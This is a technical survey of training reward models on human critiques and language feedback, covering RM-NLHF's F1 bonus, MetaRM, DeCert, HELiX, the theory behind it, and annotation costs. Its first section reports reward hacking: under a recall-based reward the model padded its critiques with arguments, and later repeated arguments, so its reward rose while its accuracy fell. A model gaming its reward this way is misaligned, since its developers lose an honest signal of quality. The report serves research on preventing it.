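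3. It matches the two lists one to one. A match must agree in meaning, in which answer it concerns, and in whether it is praise or criticism.
4. It calculates the F1 score of the match.

With $n_h$ human arguments, $n_m$ model arguments and $k$ matches, precision is $k/n_m$ and recall is $k/n_h$. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2k}{n_m + n_h}.$$

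The reward for a critique and verdict is then

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format,} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 \le 0.5, \\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5, \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. A wrong verdict earns no bonus because, in the first experiment, wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

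Suppose the human critique has two core arguments and two model critiques each cover both of them:

| Arguments in the model's critique | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | No |

Recall is perfect in both cases, so a reward based on recall alone would not distinguish them. Adding another argument can never lower recall and might produce a match, so the best strategy is to list everything. When Wang, Wang and colleagues tried recall, the model wrote more and more arguments, and its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. With F1, a critique that covers both human arguments earns the bonus only if it contains no more than five arguments in total.

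The problem continued with F1. In longer training runs, the model began to repeat the same argument. Its critiques became very long, and its bonuses rose while its verdicts got worse. The researchers added a check that gives a score of zero to any critique that repeats itself.

The threshold is strict when the human critique has a single argument, as it does after a fatal error. A model that finds the error and makes one other argument scores 0.67, but one that makes two other arguments scores 0.5 and gets no bonus, even if both of those are sound.

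The bonus also lets the model learn from pairs on which its verdicts are already reliable. The model writes eight judgements for each pair, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all eight verdicts are right, a reward for verdicts alone gives every judgement the same score, so the model learns nothing from the pair. If three of the eight critiques also match the human one and $\lambda = 1$, the average reward is 1.375, so training makes those three critiques more likely and the other five less likely.

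### Why a reward for verdicts says little about reasons

The paper's theoretical appendix writes the probability that a model produces critique $c$ and verdict $l$ for a question $x$ with answers $y_A$ and $y_B$ as

$$P(c, l \mid x, y_A, y_B) = P(c \mid x, y_A, y_B)\; P(l \mid x, y_A, y_B, c).$$

A reward for verdicts depends only on the probability of the right verdict $l$, summed over all critiques. Two models that are right equally often therefore earn the same average reward, even if one always finds the real fault and the other invents one. The bonus also rewards the choice of critique, which is the first factor.

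The appendix describes an ideal judgement as a list of qualities and their weights, both specific to the pair being compared. For a factual question, accuracy might have nearly all the weight and politeness almost none. A Bradley–Terry model has to infer the weights from patterns across the whole dataset. A model like RLBFF's can apply the right criterion to each question if someone supplies it. A model that writes critiques can generate the criteria itself, and human critiques show which criteria people chose. This distinction is useful for sorting the methods, but it doesn't prove that training a model to match human critiques improves its verdicts or reduces the data it needs.

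### Forty-nine hand-labelled critiques

The method depends on GPT-5 mini recognising when a critique is good. To choose a grader, Wang, Wang and colleagues took 49 comparisons from HelpSteer3 and labelled by hand whether a model's critique of each was correct. They then tried several ways of predicting the labels. In direct judgement, a language model reads the answers and the critique but no human critique. The table shows how many of the 49 labels each method got right:

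| Grader | Direct judgement | All arguments, F1 | All arguments, recall | Core arguments, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 42 | 46 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 38 | 40 | 42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 37 | 37 | 36 |

All three graders judged critiques more accurately when they compared them with a human critique than when they judged them directly, and the difference was large for the two cheaper graders. GPT-4o mini did far worse than chance when judging directly, which could happen if most of the critiques were flawed and it approved nearly all of them. Its task was much easier when it had a human critique for comparison.

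The evidence for choosing among the similarity measures is much weaker. Using only core arguments got three or four more critiques right than using all arguments with two of the graders, and one fewer with the third. The chosen combination, GPT-5 mini with core arguments and F1, got 86 per cent right, but with only 49 cases the true accuracy could plausibly be between 73 and 93 per cent. If the people who labelled the critiques also read the human-written ones, that would have favoured the similarity methods.

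### Predicting the bonus where nobody wrote a critique

Most preference datasets contain no critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained on 164,062 pairs, of which only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 (22 per cent) had critiques. The rest covered mathematics, code, safety, social media posts and other subjects.

Giving the bonus only where human critiques exist, and rewarding just the verdict elsewhere, can do worse than ignoring critiques altogether. This happened in a test on HelpSteer3 that used the human critiques for half of the pairs. The researchers attribute the result to conflicting signals, since the same kind of critique gets a bonus on one pair and nothing extra on another.

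They therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward. It reads the question, both answers and the generated critique, and outputs a number $\hat R$. Its training data are the pairs with human critiques, for which GPT-5 mini can calculate the true reward, and it learns by minimising the squared error. For a pair without a human critique, a right verdict earns

$$R' = 1 + \max(0,\ \hat R - 1),$$

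and a wrong verdict still earns nothing. If MetaRM predicts 1.6, a right verdict earns 1.6. If it predicts 0.7, the verdict still earns 1, so a low prediction can't cancel the reward for being right.

MetaRM first learns from critiques written by the untrained reward model. Training changes how the reward model writes, and a fixed MetaRM became less accurate as the critiques became less like those it had seen. At every step, the researchers therefore first update MetaRM on new critiques of pairs that have human references, then use it to score critiques of pairs that do not.

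The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks for two starting models, with different rewards for the half of HelpSteer3 whose human critiques the researchers set aside:

| Reward where human critiques are missing | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| Verdict plus fixed MetaRM | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Verdict plus updated MetaRM | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Updated MetaRM only | 55.8 | 61.4 |

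Updating MetaRM helped both models by less than a point, and updating it too aggressively cancelled the gain on Qwen. Dropping the separate reward for the verdict slightly improved Qwen's results but reduced Llama's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 52.0 to 35.6.

With the updated MetaRM, using half of the human critiques gave results comparable to using all of them. Half is still about 18,000 pairs with critiques, and the study tested no smaller share. Both halves also came from the same dataset, so the test provides little evidence about how well MetaRM judges critiques of mathematics or social media posts.

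### How much the human critiques added

The main experiment used all the data and seven benchmarks. The paper gives an average of 64.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model, but its seven scores average 63.4. The following table uses averages recalculated from the individual scores:

| 7-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 57.6 |
| RRM | 58.9 |
| RM-NLHF's training data, reward for verdicts only | 61.6 |
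| RM-NLHF, bonus for wrong verdicts too | 62.8 |
| RM-NLHF, MetaRM also trained on pairs without human critiques | 63.3 |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4 |

RM-NLHF is 5.8 points ahead of RM-R1, which started from the same model. Most of that lead comes from differences in training other than the bonus, since a model rewarded for verdicts alone already scored 61.6 on the same data. The bonus added 1.9 points, although the printed average suggests 3.2. It helped on all seven benchmarks, by between 0.4 points on LitBench, where the labels come from readers' upvotes, and 3.2 points.

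The correction also weakens another of the paper's conclusions. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that MetaRM works better when it is trained only on HelpSteer3, and infer that those critiques transfer well to other subjects. With the corrected average, the two versions perform practically equally.

The version with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.0, compared with 70.4 for an RM-R1 model of the same size and 74.6 for GPT-5. The paper has no 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data for verdicts alone, so it's not clear how much the critiques contributed at that size. At the smaller size, Skywork-Reward, a good scalar model, still scored higher than RM-NLHF, with 68.7.

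The critiques changed more than the accuracy figures did. On HelpSteer3, the model trained with the bonus used 4,436 different verbs and adjectives, compared with 1,633 for the model trained for verdicts. It also wrote "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. This fits the idea that it had learned to look for faults, although a large vocabulary is not evidence that the faults are real.

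The effect on practical tasks is better evidence. The researchers had each reward model pick the best of eight programs written by a small language model. Programs picked by the model trained for verdicts passed a coding test 75.0 per cent of the time, slightly below the 77.1 per cent for unselected programs. RM-NLHF's picks passed 86.0 per cent of the time. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to edit answers, changing only what the critiques mentioned. RM-NLHF's critiques led to better results than the other model's in coding, mathematics and difficult user questions, though the gains in the last two were small.

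Finally, the researchers trained a chatbot with each reward model and had four language models compare the chatbots' answers. The chatbot trained with RM-NLHF won 52 per cent of the comparisons on average and lost 39 per cent, and its answers were shorter. All four judges preferred it, by margins of about 5 to 23 points. The human critiques therefore seem to have helped more than the 1.9-point improvement on benchmarks suggests.

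When run in parallel with the model's writing, the extra grading lengthened each training step by 26 per cent for the small model and 17 per cent for the large one. These figures exclude collecting the critiques, which the researchers describe as expensive and hard to do well.

### A sound critique that nobody wrote

The main objection to this kind of training is that a person's critique is only one of many good ones. Suppose a program is slow and has a security hole. The person's critique mentions only the speed, and the model's mentions only the hole. The model's F1 is zero, so it gets no bonus. If other critiques of the same pair mention speed, training makes the better critique less likely. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) write in *Judging the Justification*, "A rationale may differ from a reference yet remain valid". They add that a critique can resemble the reference and still make unsupported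 claims.

RM-NLHF limits the damage, because the bonus never exceeds the reward for a correct verdict. But such mismatches are probably common, given how few criteria passed RLBFF's agreement filter.

The same problem affects measurements of how well models reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues asked 19 language models for their five main reasons and found that even the best gave only about 40 per cent of the reasons people had given. This figure would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of one person's reasons a second person would give. If that share is 50 per cent, the best models are already close to the level of agreement between people.

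Some mismatches are clearly due to the model. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. The explanation from OpenAI's o3 included one of the human critic's four points, that one answer broke the limit. The smaller o3-mini picked the same winner, but its explanation cited the winning answer's emoji and its label "Under 100 Characters". Across the test, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini gave about half as many of the human reasons as o3.

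Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained on human reasons, with a reward that depends on their order. If the model lists its reasons from most to least important, the score is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{k} \text{P@}k \cdot I(k),$$

where $I(k)$ is 1 if reason $k$ matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $\text{P@}k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. With two human reasons, a list of three scores 1 if the matches come first and 0.58 if they come last. But a list of ten that starts with the two matches also scores 1, so this measure tolerates the long lists that F1 penalises.

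The reward is the score for matching human reasons, multiplied by 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right verdict with no matching reasons therefore gets 0, whereas RM-NLHF would give it 1. Training with this stricter reward, rather than on verdicts alone, raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 76.8 to 82.9. It also raised the share of human reasons that the model gave on HelpSteer3 from 25.1 to 37.2 per cent. On creative writing, which different people had annotated, the share rose only from 23.9 to 25.3 per cent, so part of what the model learned may be specific to HelpSteer3's annotators and the instructions they followed.

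### Checking reasons without a human critique

Lai and colleagues keep the reference but have a language model write most of it. For datasets that contain only choices, Gemini 3 Pro sees which answer people preferred and explains why, much as the teacher does in RationalRewards. The reward is 1 only if the verdict is right and the critique agrees with the reference. On HelpSteer3, this training lowered the share of a 14-billion-parameter model's correct verdicts that came with flawed critiques from 40.0 to 29.2 per cent, while training on verdicts alone raised it to 46.9 per cent. However, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and graded the critiques, and its own rate of flawed critiques was by far the lowest, at 5.6 per cent, so the measure may partly reward reasoning that resembles Gemini's.

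*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* trains a reward model to list criteria and judge which answer is better on each. A separate model also judges the answers on one criterion at a time, without seeing the final verdict. The reward model gets a higher reward when the two agree, so it can't simply rate its preferred answer as better on every criterion. On criteria that people had also mentioned, its judgements were 65.8 per cent accurate, up from 54.3 per cent when it was rewarded only for its verdicts. The separate model learned from a larger language model's judgements, so it may repeat that model's mistakes.

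Sun, Bai and colleagues use no reference critique at all. Their system, DeCert, gives a critique three scores between 0 and 1:

- Soundness measures whether the answers support its claims and whether its conclusions follow.
- Coverage measures how many of the important issues it addresses. A language model lists these issues from the answers alone.
- Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

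The overall score is the cube root of the three scores' product rather than their average, because good coverage should not make up for a verdict that doesn't follow. A critique with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, whereas the average would be 0.63. When all the sampled verdicts for a pair are right, DeCert trains the model to prefer the critique with the highest score to the one with the lowest.

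Under this system, the critic who found the security hole would get credit if the hole was real and on the list of issues. The list is the weak point because, as RubricBench showed, language models often miss criteria that experts consider important. Still, DeCert made critiques more like human ones without training on human critiques. Its score for agreement with human reasons rose from 0.21 to 0.26.

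The researchers also edited one answer in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the critique changed to match. For a Llama model, the critique did so 88.9 per cent of the time after training, up from 64.5 per cent before. The critiques evidently depended more on the content of the answers after training, although Sun, Bai and colleagues note that this does not show that the written reasons produced the verdict.

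All of these methods need something to evaluate the reward model's judgements, and that evaluator may need checking too. *ReflectRM* (2026) has the reward model compare its own critiques, which removes the need for a second model, but the comparison is still a judgement that may need checking. *DUAL RM* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by measuring the effect of a critique. A generative model names criteria and revises the answer to meet them, and a scalar reward model measures how much each criterion improved the answer. A useful reason can then earn credit even if no person mentioned it. But improvement is measured by the scalar model's scores, so if that model favoured longer answers, "add more detail" would look like good criticism.

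## Why an explanation can carry more than a comparison

A comparison carries at most one bit. If the person also names one of $K$ possible reasons, the reason can add as many as $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 5 bits when $K = 32$.

Suppose a single feature out of 32 decides which answer someone prefers. A program that designs its own pairs can test half the remaining features at a time, starting with one answer that is better on 16 of them and another that is better on the other 16. The person's first choice leaves 16 candidates, and later choices leave 8, 4, 2 and 1. This takes five comparisons, and no way of choosing pairs can guarantee fewer. One truthful sentence, such as "because it has fewer errors", can also identify the feature, but only if the listener already knows the 32 features and understands which of them the sentence refers to.

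Five comparisons is the best case. If each feature favours one answer or the other at random, about one wrong feature will still fit the choices after five comparisons, and it takes about ten comparisons to make that unlikely. If the person picks the better answer only 73 per cent of the time, each comparison carries at most 0.16 bits, so the program needs at least 31 comparisons. And if two features always go together, as size and colour did in the toy-box example, no number of comparisons will show which one the person is judging by.

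A sentence can also carry less information than the maximum. If people name the wrong feature 10 per cent of the time, at random, a reason still carries about 4 bits. Predictability reduces the information more. If the listener is already 90 per cent sure that the reason will be accuracy, and considers the other 31 features equally likely, hearing the reason adds only 0.96 bits on average. Many of the criteria in RLBFF were predictable in this way.

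### Ruling out what the feedback contradicts

Most feedback does not come from a fixed list of reasons. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, by Xu, Nie and colleagues, therefore measures feedback by what it rules out. In their setting, a program tries an action, receives feedback in words and tries again. Every action has a reward between 0 and 1, but the program never sees it. The aim is to keep regret low, meaning the total reward missed by not always taking the best action.

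A hypothesis is a description of the problem that determines each action's reward and the feedback it would receive. In film recommendation, it might describe the user's tastes. A verifier takes an action $a$, feedback $o$ and a hypothesis $\eta$, and returns a loss $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback.

Suppose there are three hypotheses about a coin: it lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The program bets on heads and receives the feedback "match". This rules out the first hypothesis but not the other two, so the verifier gives both a loss of 0 even though only one can be true.

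The theory makes three assumptions:

1. The program can work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis.
2. It has a verifier.
3. The feedback is unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis has the lowest loss on average.

### How many attempts can still be surprising

The difficulty of a problem depends on how long the program can keep encountering actions whose rewards it cannot predict from earlier feedback. Xu and colleagues call their measure of this the transfer eluder dimension. It adapts the eluder dimension, an older measure for learning from numerical rewards. When the transfer eluder dimension is small, a few pieces of feedback are enough to determine the rewards of all actions.

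For the exact definition, suppose that $\eta'$ is true and the program is considering $\eta$. Let $f_{\eta'}(a)$ be the distribution of feedback on action $a$ if $\eta'$ is true. The evidence against $\eta$ from that action is its expected loss above the minimum:

$$D(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_{\eta'}(a)}[\ell(a,o,\eta)] - \min_{\eta''}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_{\eta'}(a)}[\ell(a,o,\eta'')].$$

An action $a$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on earlier actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if, for every pair of hypotheses,

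$$\sum_{i=1}^n D(a_i) \le \epsilon^2 \quad\text{implies}\quad |r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)| \le \epsilon.$$

An action $a$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on earlier actions if any two hypotheses that the earlier feedback can barely distinguish also nearly agree on the reward of $a$. Otherwise, $a$ is $\epsilon$-independent. The transfer eluder dimension, $\dim_{TE}$, is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is $\epsilon'$-independent of the ones before it, for some $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$.

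### Finding a hidden sequence of steps

Xu and colleagues illustrate the measure with a problem whose solution is a hidden sequence of $L$ steps, each with $S$ options. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The table gives their results for four kinds of feedback, with $S=10$ and $L=5$ as an example. The last two columns come from counting the possible sequences.

| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the dimension | For $S=10$, $L=5$, up to constants | Most failures for a careful learner | Bits from the first attempt |
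|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | $S^L$ | 100,000 | 99,999 | 0.0002 |
| First wrong step | $S \cdot L$ | 50 | 45 | 0.5 |
| First wrong step and its correction | $L$ | 5 | 5 | 3.7 |
| The whole answer | constant | 1 | 1 | 16.6 |

If the learner is told only "right" or "wrong", it has to try the sequences one by one. If it is told which step went wrong first, it can try options for the first step until that step is right, then move on to the second, with at most nine failures per step. If it is also told the correct option, it fails at most once per step.

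Right-or-wrong feedback can carry up to one bit, but the last column shows that it carries almost nothing here, because the first attempt is almost certain to be wrong. Naming the first wrong step carries only half a bit, because it is step one nine times out of ten. A correction carries more because it is much harder to predict. Song and colleagues similarly place text feedback between a one-bit label and a full demonstration.

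The exponential gap also depends on the learner starting with no idea of the answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from final outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on each step, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. Random attempts at the hidden sequence don't provide that coverage, since only one in 100,000 is right. A language model that already solves a problem one time in ten can learn much more easily from right-or-wrong feedback.

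### An algorithm with a guarantee

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, repeats three steps:

1. Keep the hypotheses whose average loss on the feedback so far is close to the lowest.
2. If one action is best under all of them, take it.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis.

The third step is deliberately optimistic, so that the program tries actions that might turn out to be very good. After $T$ attempts, the regret is at most

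$$\tilde O\!\left(T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{\dim_{TE}}\right),$$

where $N$ is roughly the number of hypotheses the verifier can tell apart, and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Since $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per attempt approaches zero. Halving the average takes about 16 times as many attempts. For some verifiers, such as one based on squared error, the bound improves to order $\sqrt T$, and halving takes only four times as many.

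The bound describes how regret grows but is far too loose to predict how many attempts a task needs. In the hidden-step problem with corrections, a careful learner fails at most five times. With the constants from the proof, the bound allows the learner to fail every time until about attempt 370,000.

The researchers tested a practical version on two games, Battleship and Minesweeper, with up to 20 turns each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed three hypotheses about the board, each with a move, and then scored every move under every hypothesis. The baseline was the same model proposing one hypothesis and one move. HELiX collected more of the hidden reward in both games, by a large margin in Minesweeper. It also used far more text:

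| Tokens used (Xu and colleagues) | Baseline | HELiX | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | 698,873 | 2,812,856 | 4.02 |
| Minesweeper | 553,389 | 2,064,156 | 3.73 |

Some of the advantage may therefore come from the extra computation. More importantly, HELiX and the baseline received the same feedback, so the games test a way of using language feedback, not whether such feedback is better than numerical rewards or comparisons. The feedback was also always accurate, because the game software wrote it.

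### When the assumptions fail

The first assumption is the hardest to meet in reward modelling. A program can know that a user wants clear answers without knowing which answers are clear, and identifying them is much of what a reward model has to learn. If the program's estimate of each reward can be wrong by up to $\delta$, the bound grows by $2\delta T$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this allows an extra loss of 0.1 per attempt, however long the program continues.

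The verifier can also make mistakes. If its average loss for the true hypothesis can exceed the minimum by $\Delta$, the bound gains a term proportional to $\sqrt\Delta$ per attempt. Small errors therefore have a disproportionately large effect on the bound. For example, when $\Delta$ is 0.01, $\sqrt\Delta$ is 0.1.

The practical version of HELiX asks the language model for hypotheses that fit the feedback and has no separate verifier. The researchers checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the candidates at about 96 per cent of steps. But the model could also invent impossible hypotheses. In one published transcript, it looked for a two-cell ship, although the ships in the game had three, four and five cells.

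The third assumption allows random errors in the feedback because they average out, but consistent errors don't average out. If someone always complains about a robot's speed when the real problem is its noise, more feedback will only add support for the wrong hypothesis. HELiX also never restores a hypothesis it has discarded. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, in which the program must test a constraint suggested by feedback before relying on it.

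Even accurate feedback need not be informative. Xu and colleagues prove that language feedback is no harder to learn from than numerical rewards, as measured by the two dimensions, if for some constant $C$, every action and every alternative hypothesis $\eta$,

$$|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|^2 \le C\,D(a).$$

When two hypotheses disagree about an action's reward, the feedback on that action must help tell them apart. "Well done" doesn't meet this requirement if the person says it about both good and mediocre answers.

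Feedback can fail this condition and still be very useful. If it always names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the other actions, the transfer eluder dimension can be infinite, yet the program needs only one piece of feedback to choose the best action. HELiX handles this case through its second step, but a reward model would still have no basis for ranking the other actions.

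### Comparisons are a different baseline

All these results compare language with a numerical reward for each attempt. Comparisons do not satisfy the condition above, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. The framework can represent comparisons, but Xu and colleagues do not prove that explanations are better.

Learning from comparisons need not be much harder than learning from rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that, for many models of preference, existing algorithms for learning from numerical rewards can also learn from preferences with little or no overhead.

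Comparisons can even be much better than right-or-wrong feedback. In the earlier example of the hidden five-step sequence, a person could compare two attempts by how many steps are right, and declare a tie if the numbers are equal. The program can then test two options for a step at once by showing two attempts that differ only in that step. It finds the right option in at most five comparisons, and the whole sequence in at most 25. If the person instead names the first wrong step, the program may fail 45 times.

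Both kinds of feedback require a person who can recognise a correct step in an otherwise wrong attempt. If the person can only tell whether the whole sequence works, nearly every comparison is a tie, and the search can take about 50,000 comparisons. The exponential gap is therefore between feedback on individual steps and feedback on the whole sequence, and comparisons can provide either.

### Learning a rule that applies to new cases

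HELiX searches for good actions, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has commented on. Xu and colleagues extend their analysis to problems where the context changes between attempts, but they still measure success by regret. Two other lines of theory deal with learning a reusable rule.

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, study a learner that labels items and justifies each label by pointing to an earlier item. If the learner calls a horse a zebra because the horse resembles a zebra it has seen, the teacher replies that this animal is a horse and, unlike the earlier zebra, has no stripes.

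In one example, every item has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and a single unknown feature determines the label. Without explanations, an unfavourable sequence of items can make the learner wrong every time, because infinitely many features always fit the labels seen so far. With explanations, the learner makes at most one mistake, because the first correction identifies the feature.

This result applies to reward learning if each item is a pair of answers, each feature is whether the first answer is better in some respect, and the label is the person's choice. It then extends the counting argument from 32 features to infinitely many, and the learner acquires a rule for judging new pairs. It still makes the strong assumptions that only one feature matters and that the learner understands its name perfectly.

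Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, provide a formula for less extreme cases. They study examples that come with both an answer and the reasoning behind it. For a finite set of candidate rules $\mathcal H$ that includes the true one, the following number of examples is enough to get the error rate down to $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m = \frac{\ln|\mathcal H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}.$$

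Each rule with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ has some probability of giving both the same answer and the same reasoning as the true rule. $I(\varepsilon)$ is minus the logarithm of the largest of these probabilities. If only the answers have to match, $I(\varepsilon)$ is approximately $\varepsilon$.

In reward learning, the answer would be the person's choice between two options, and the reasoning would be their stated reason. Suppose there are a million candidate rules, and the developer wants an error rate of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Choices alone require about 1,700 comparisons. If every rule with an error rate above 1 per cent would give a different choice or reason from the person's on at least half of the pairs, $I$ is at least 0.69 and 25 comparisons with reasons are enough. Fewer comparisons are needed because the reasons help rule out bad rules that usually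 make the right choice but give the wrong reason.

Altabaa and colleagues prove that $I(\varepsilon)$ is never less than $\varepsilon$, so in this setting reasoning cannot increase the number of examples needed. But this holds only if one of the candidate rules fits both the answers and the reasoning. If some rule predicts every answer but none reproduces the reasoning, a learner that tries to match both will score all the rules as equally bad. It would do better to ignore the reasoning. This could happen with a reward model if people choose for one reason and give another.

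The formula also counts errors only on pairs like those in the training data, so it leaves out a major benefit of explanations. In the toy-box example, "prefer large" and "prefer red" would count as equally correct, although the stated reason distinguishes between them.

### What a false explanation can cost

Bar Oz and colleagues also examine what happens when the teacher is sometimes wrong. If a learner makes at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect teacher, and the teacher gives false feedback in up to $k$ rounds, a simple method makes at most

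$$(k+1)d + k$$

mistakes. With $d=10$ and $k=20$, that is 230. For some problems, no method can guarantee fewer than 188. When the learner gets only labels, the corresponding bound grows with $k + \sqrt{kd} + d$, which is much slower when both numbers are large.

Those worst cases are contrived. Their explanations work like pieces of a shared secret, which reveal nothing until the learner has $d$ pieces that belong together. One false label can make the learner collect useless pieces, which it cannot detect until it has made $d$ mistakes. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) proves a better bound for a more natural case, in which the items fall into $m$ groups and a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. In this case, the learner makes at most $m(m-1)+mk$ mistakes, so each false round can still cause up to $m$ mistakes.

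Limiting the influence of each remark can also limit the damage a misleading one does. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) analyses how to choose a language model to suit a user. In its analysis, one unit of misleading language raises the bound on regret by at most one unit, and one unit of informative language lowers it by one. A reward model could do the same by letting each stated reason shift its estimates without ruling anything out. It could then recover more easily from false reasons, though it would learn more slowly from true ones.

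## How much data explanations have saved in practice

A method can need fewer labels and still cost more, because an explained comparison takes longer to produce than a plain one. Scheurer and colleagues timed their annotators, who worked on summaries of Reddit posts. Choosing between two summaries took 61.5 seconds on average, and writing a comment on a third took 182.5 seconds. Suppose a reward model could reach the same accuracy with 1,000 plain comparisons or with 400 comparisons that each come with such a comment:

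| | Plain comparisons | Comparisons with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number needed | 1,000 | 400 |
| Seconds each | 61.5 | 244 |
| Total hours | 17.1 | 27.1 |

The comments cut the number of labels by 60 per cent but raise the annotators' total time by 59 per cent. If a comparison takes $t_c$ seconds and explaining it adds $t_e$, explanations save time only when each explained comparison replaces more than $1 + t_e/t_c$ plain ones, a threshold of about four in this case.

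When comparisons are slow, an explained comparison has to replace far fewer plain ones to break even on annotation time. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had people judge pairs of long answers to difficult questions about a document. A plain comparison took 419 seconds. When annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, the task took 455 seconds, so an explained comparison would have to replace only 1.09 plain ones. Most of the time presumably went on reading, which both tasks require. In Yang and colleagues' robot study, a typed correction took less time than a comparison.

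The choice of unit can also make a method look better than it is. CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each disliked passage, with every rewrite adding a training pair. By their count, one annotation yields about ten pairs, which makes their method more than nine times faster per pair. They caution against simply counting pairs, and their results support this, since a chatbot trained on 1,303 of these pairs was hardly better than one trained on 277.

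The size of a finished dataset can also understate the work that went into it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people judge most pairs, then dropped pairs with too much disagreement or no overall preference. Producing the remaining 7,118 pairs took roughly 30,000 judgements or more.

### Time, pay and agreement

Few papers report what feedback costs. In *MINT* (2023), which tests language models on tasks with several turns, people took an average of 96 seconds to write feedback on one turn. At an average wage of $33.82 an hour, that is about 90 cents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a plain comparison takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes and costs 10 to 70 cents. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 per comparison from the cost of an older dataset. These prices come from different tasks and annotators,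 so they can't reliably show how many comparisons could be bought for the price of one piece of written feedback.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) offers a closer comparison. The same group of workers spent about six minutes per question whether they were marking the errors in one answer or comparing four answers in pairs. Four answers make six pairs, so marking the errors in one answer took about as long as six comparisons.

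Better tools can also help people make comparisons faster. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a small study in which people who could compare whole groups of robot movements on screen gave 86.7 per cent more preferences in the same time. The study was too small to support a claim of statistical significance, but a fair baseline would use an interface of this kind.

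Developers often pay several people to judge the same item when labels are noisy, so agreement between annotators affects cost. Workers in the error-marking study agreed more on each type of error than on comparisons, which the researchers attribute to more concrete definitions. By contrast, CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, but hardly at all on the exact passages and reasons. They didn't have to mark every fault, so they may have noticed different things without disagreeing. Even so, it is harder to check one person's reasons against another's than to check their choices.

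### A threefold saving with machine-written rationales

One of the clearest savings per label comes from Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*. A language model wrote their rationales, and they trained no separate reward model. They extended direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot so that preferred answers become more probable relative to rejected ones. The reward in DPO is implicit:

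$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the chatbot in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The reward is therefore high for answers that training has made more probable. DPO puts these rewards into the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

To add a rationale $\rho$, Just and colleagues start from the probability that someone prefers $y_w$ and also gives that rationale. By the chain rule, it is the probability of the preference multiplied by the probability of the rationale given the preference. Taking logarithms and adding a weight $\gamma$ gives the loss

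$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big) - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(\rho \mid x, y_w \succ y_l).$$

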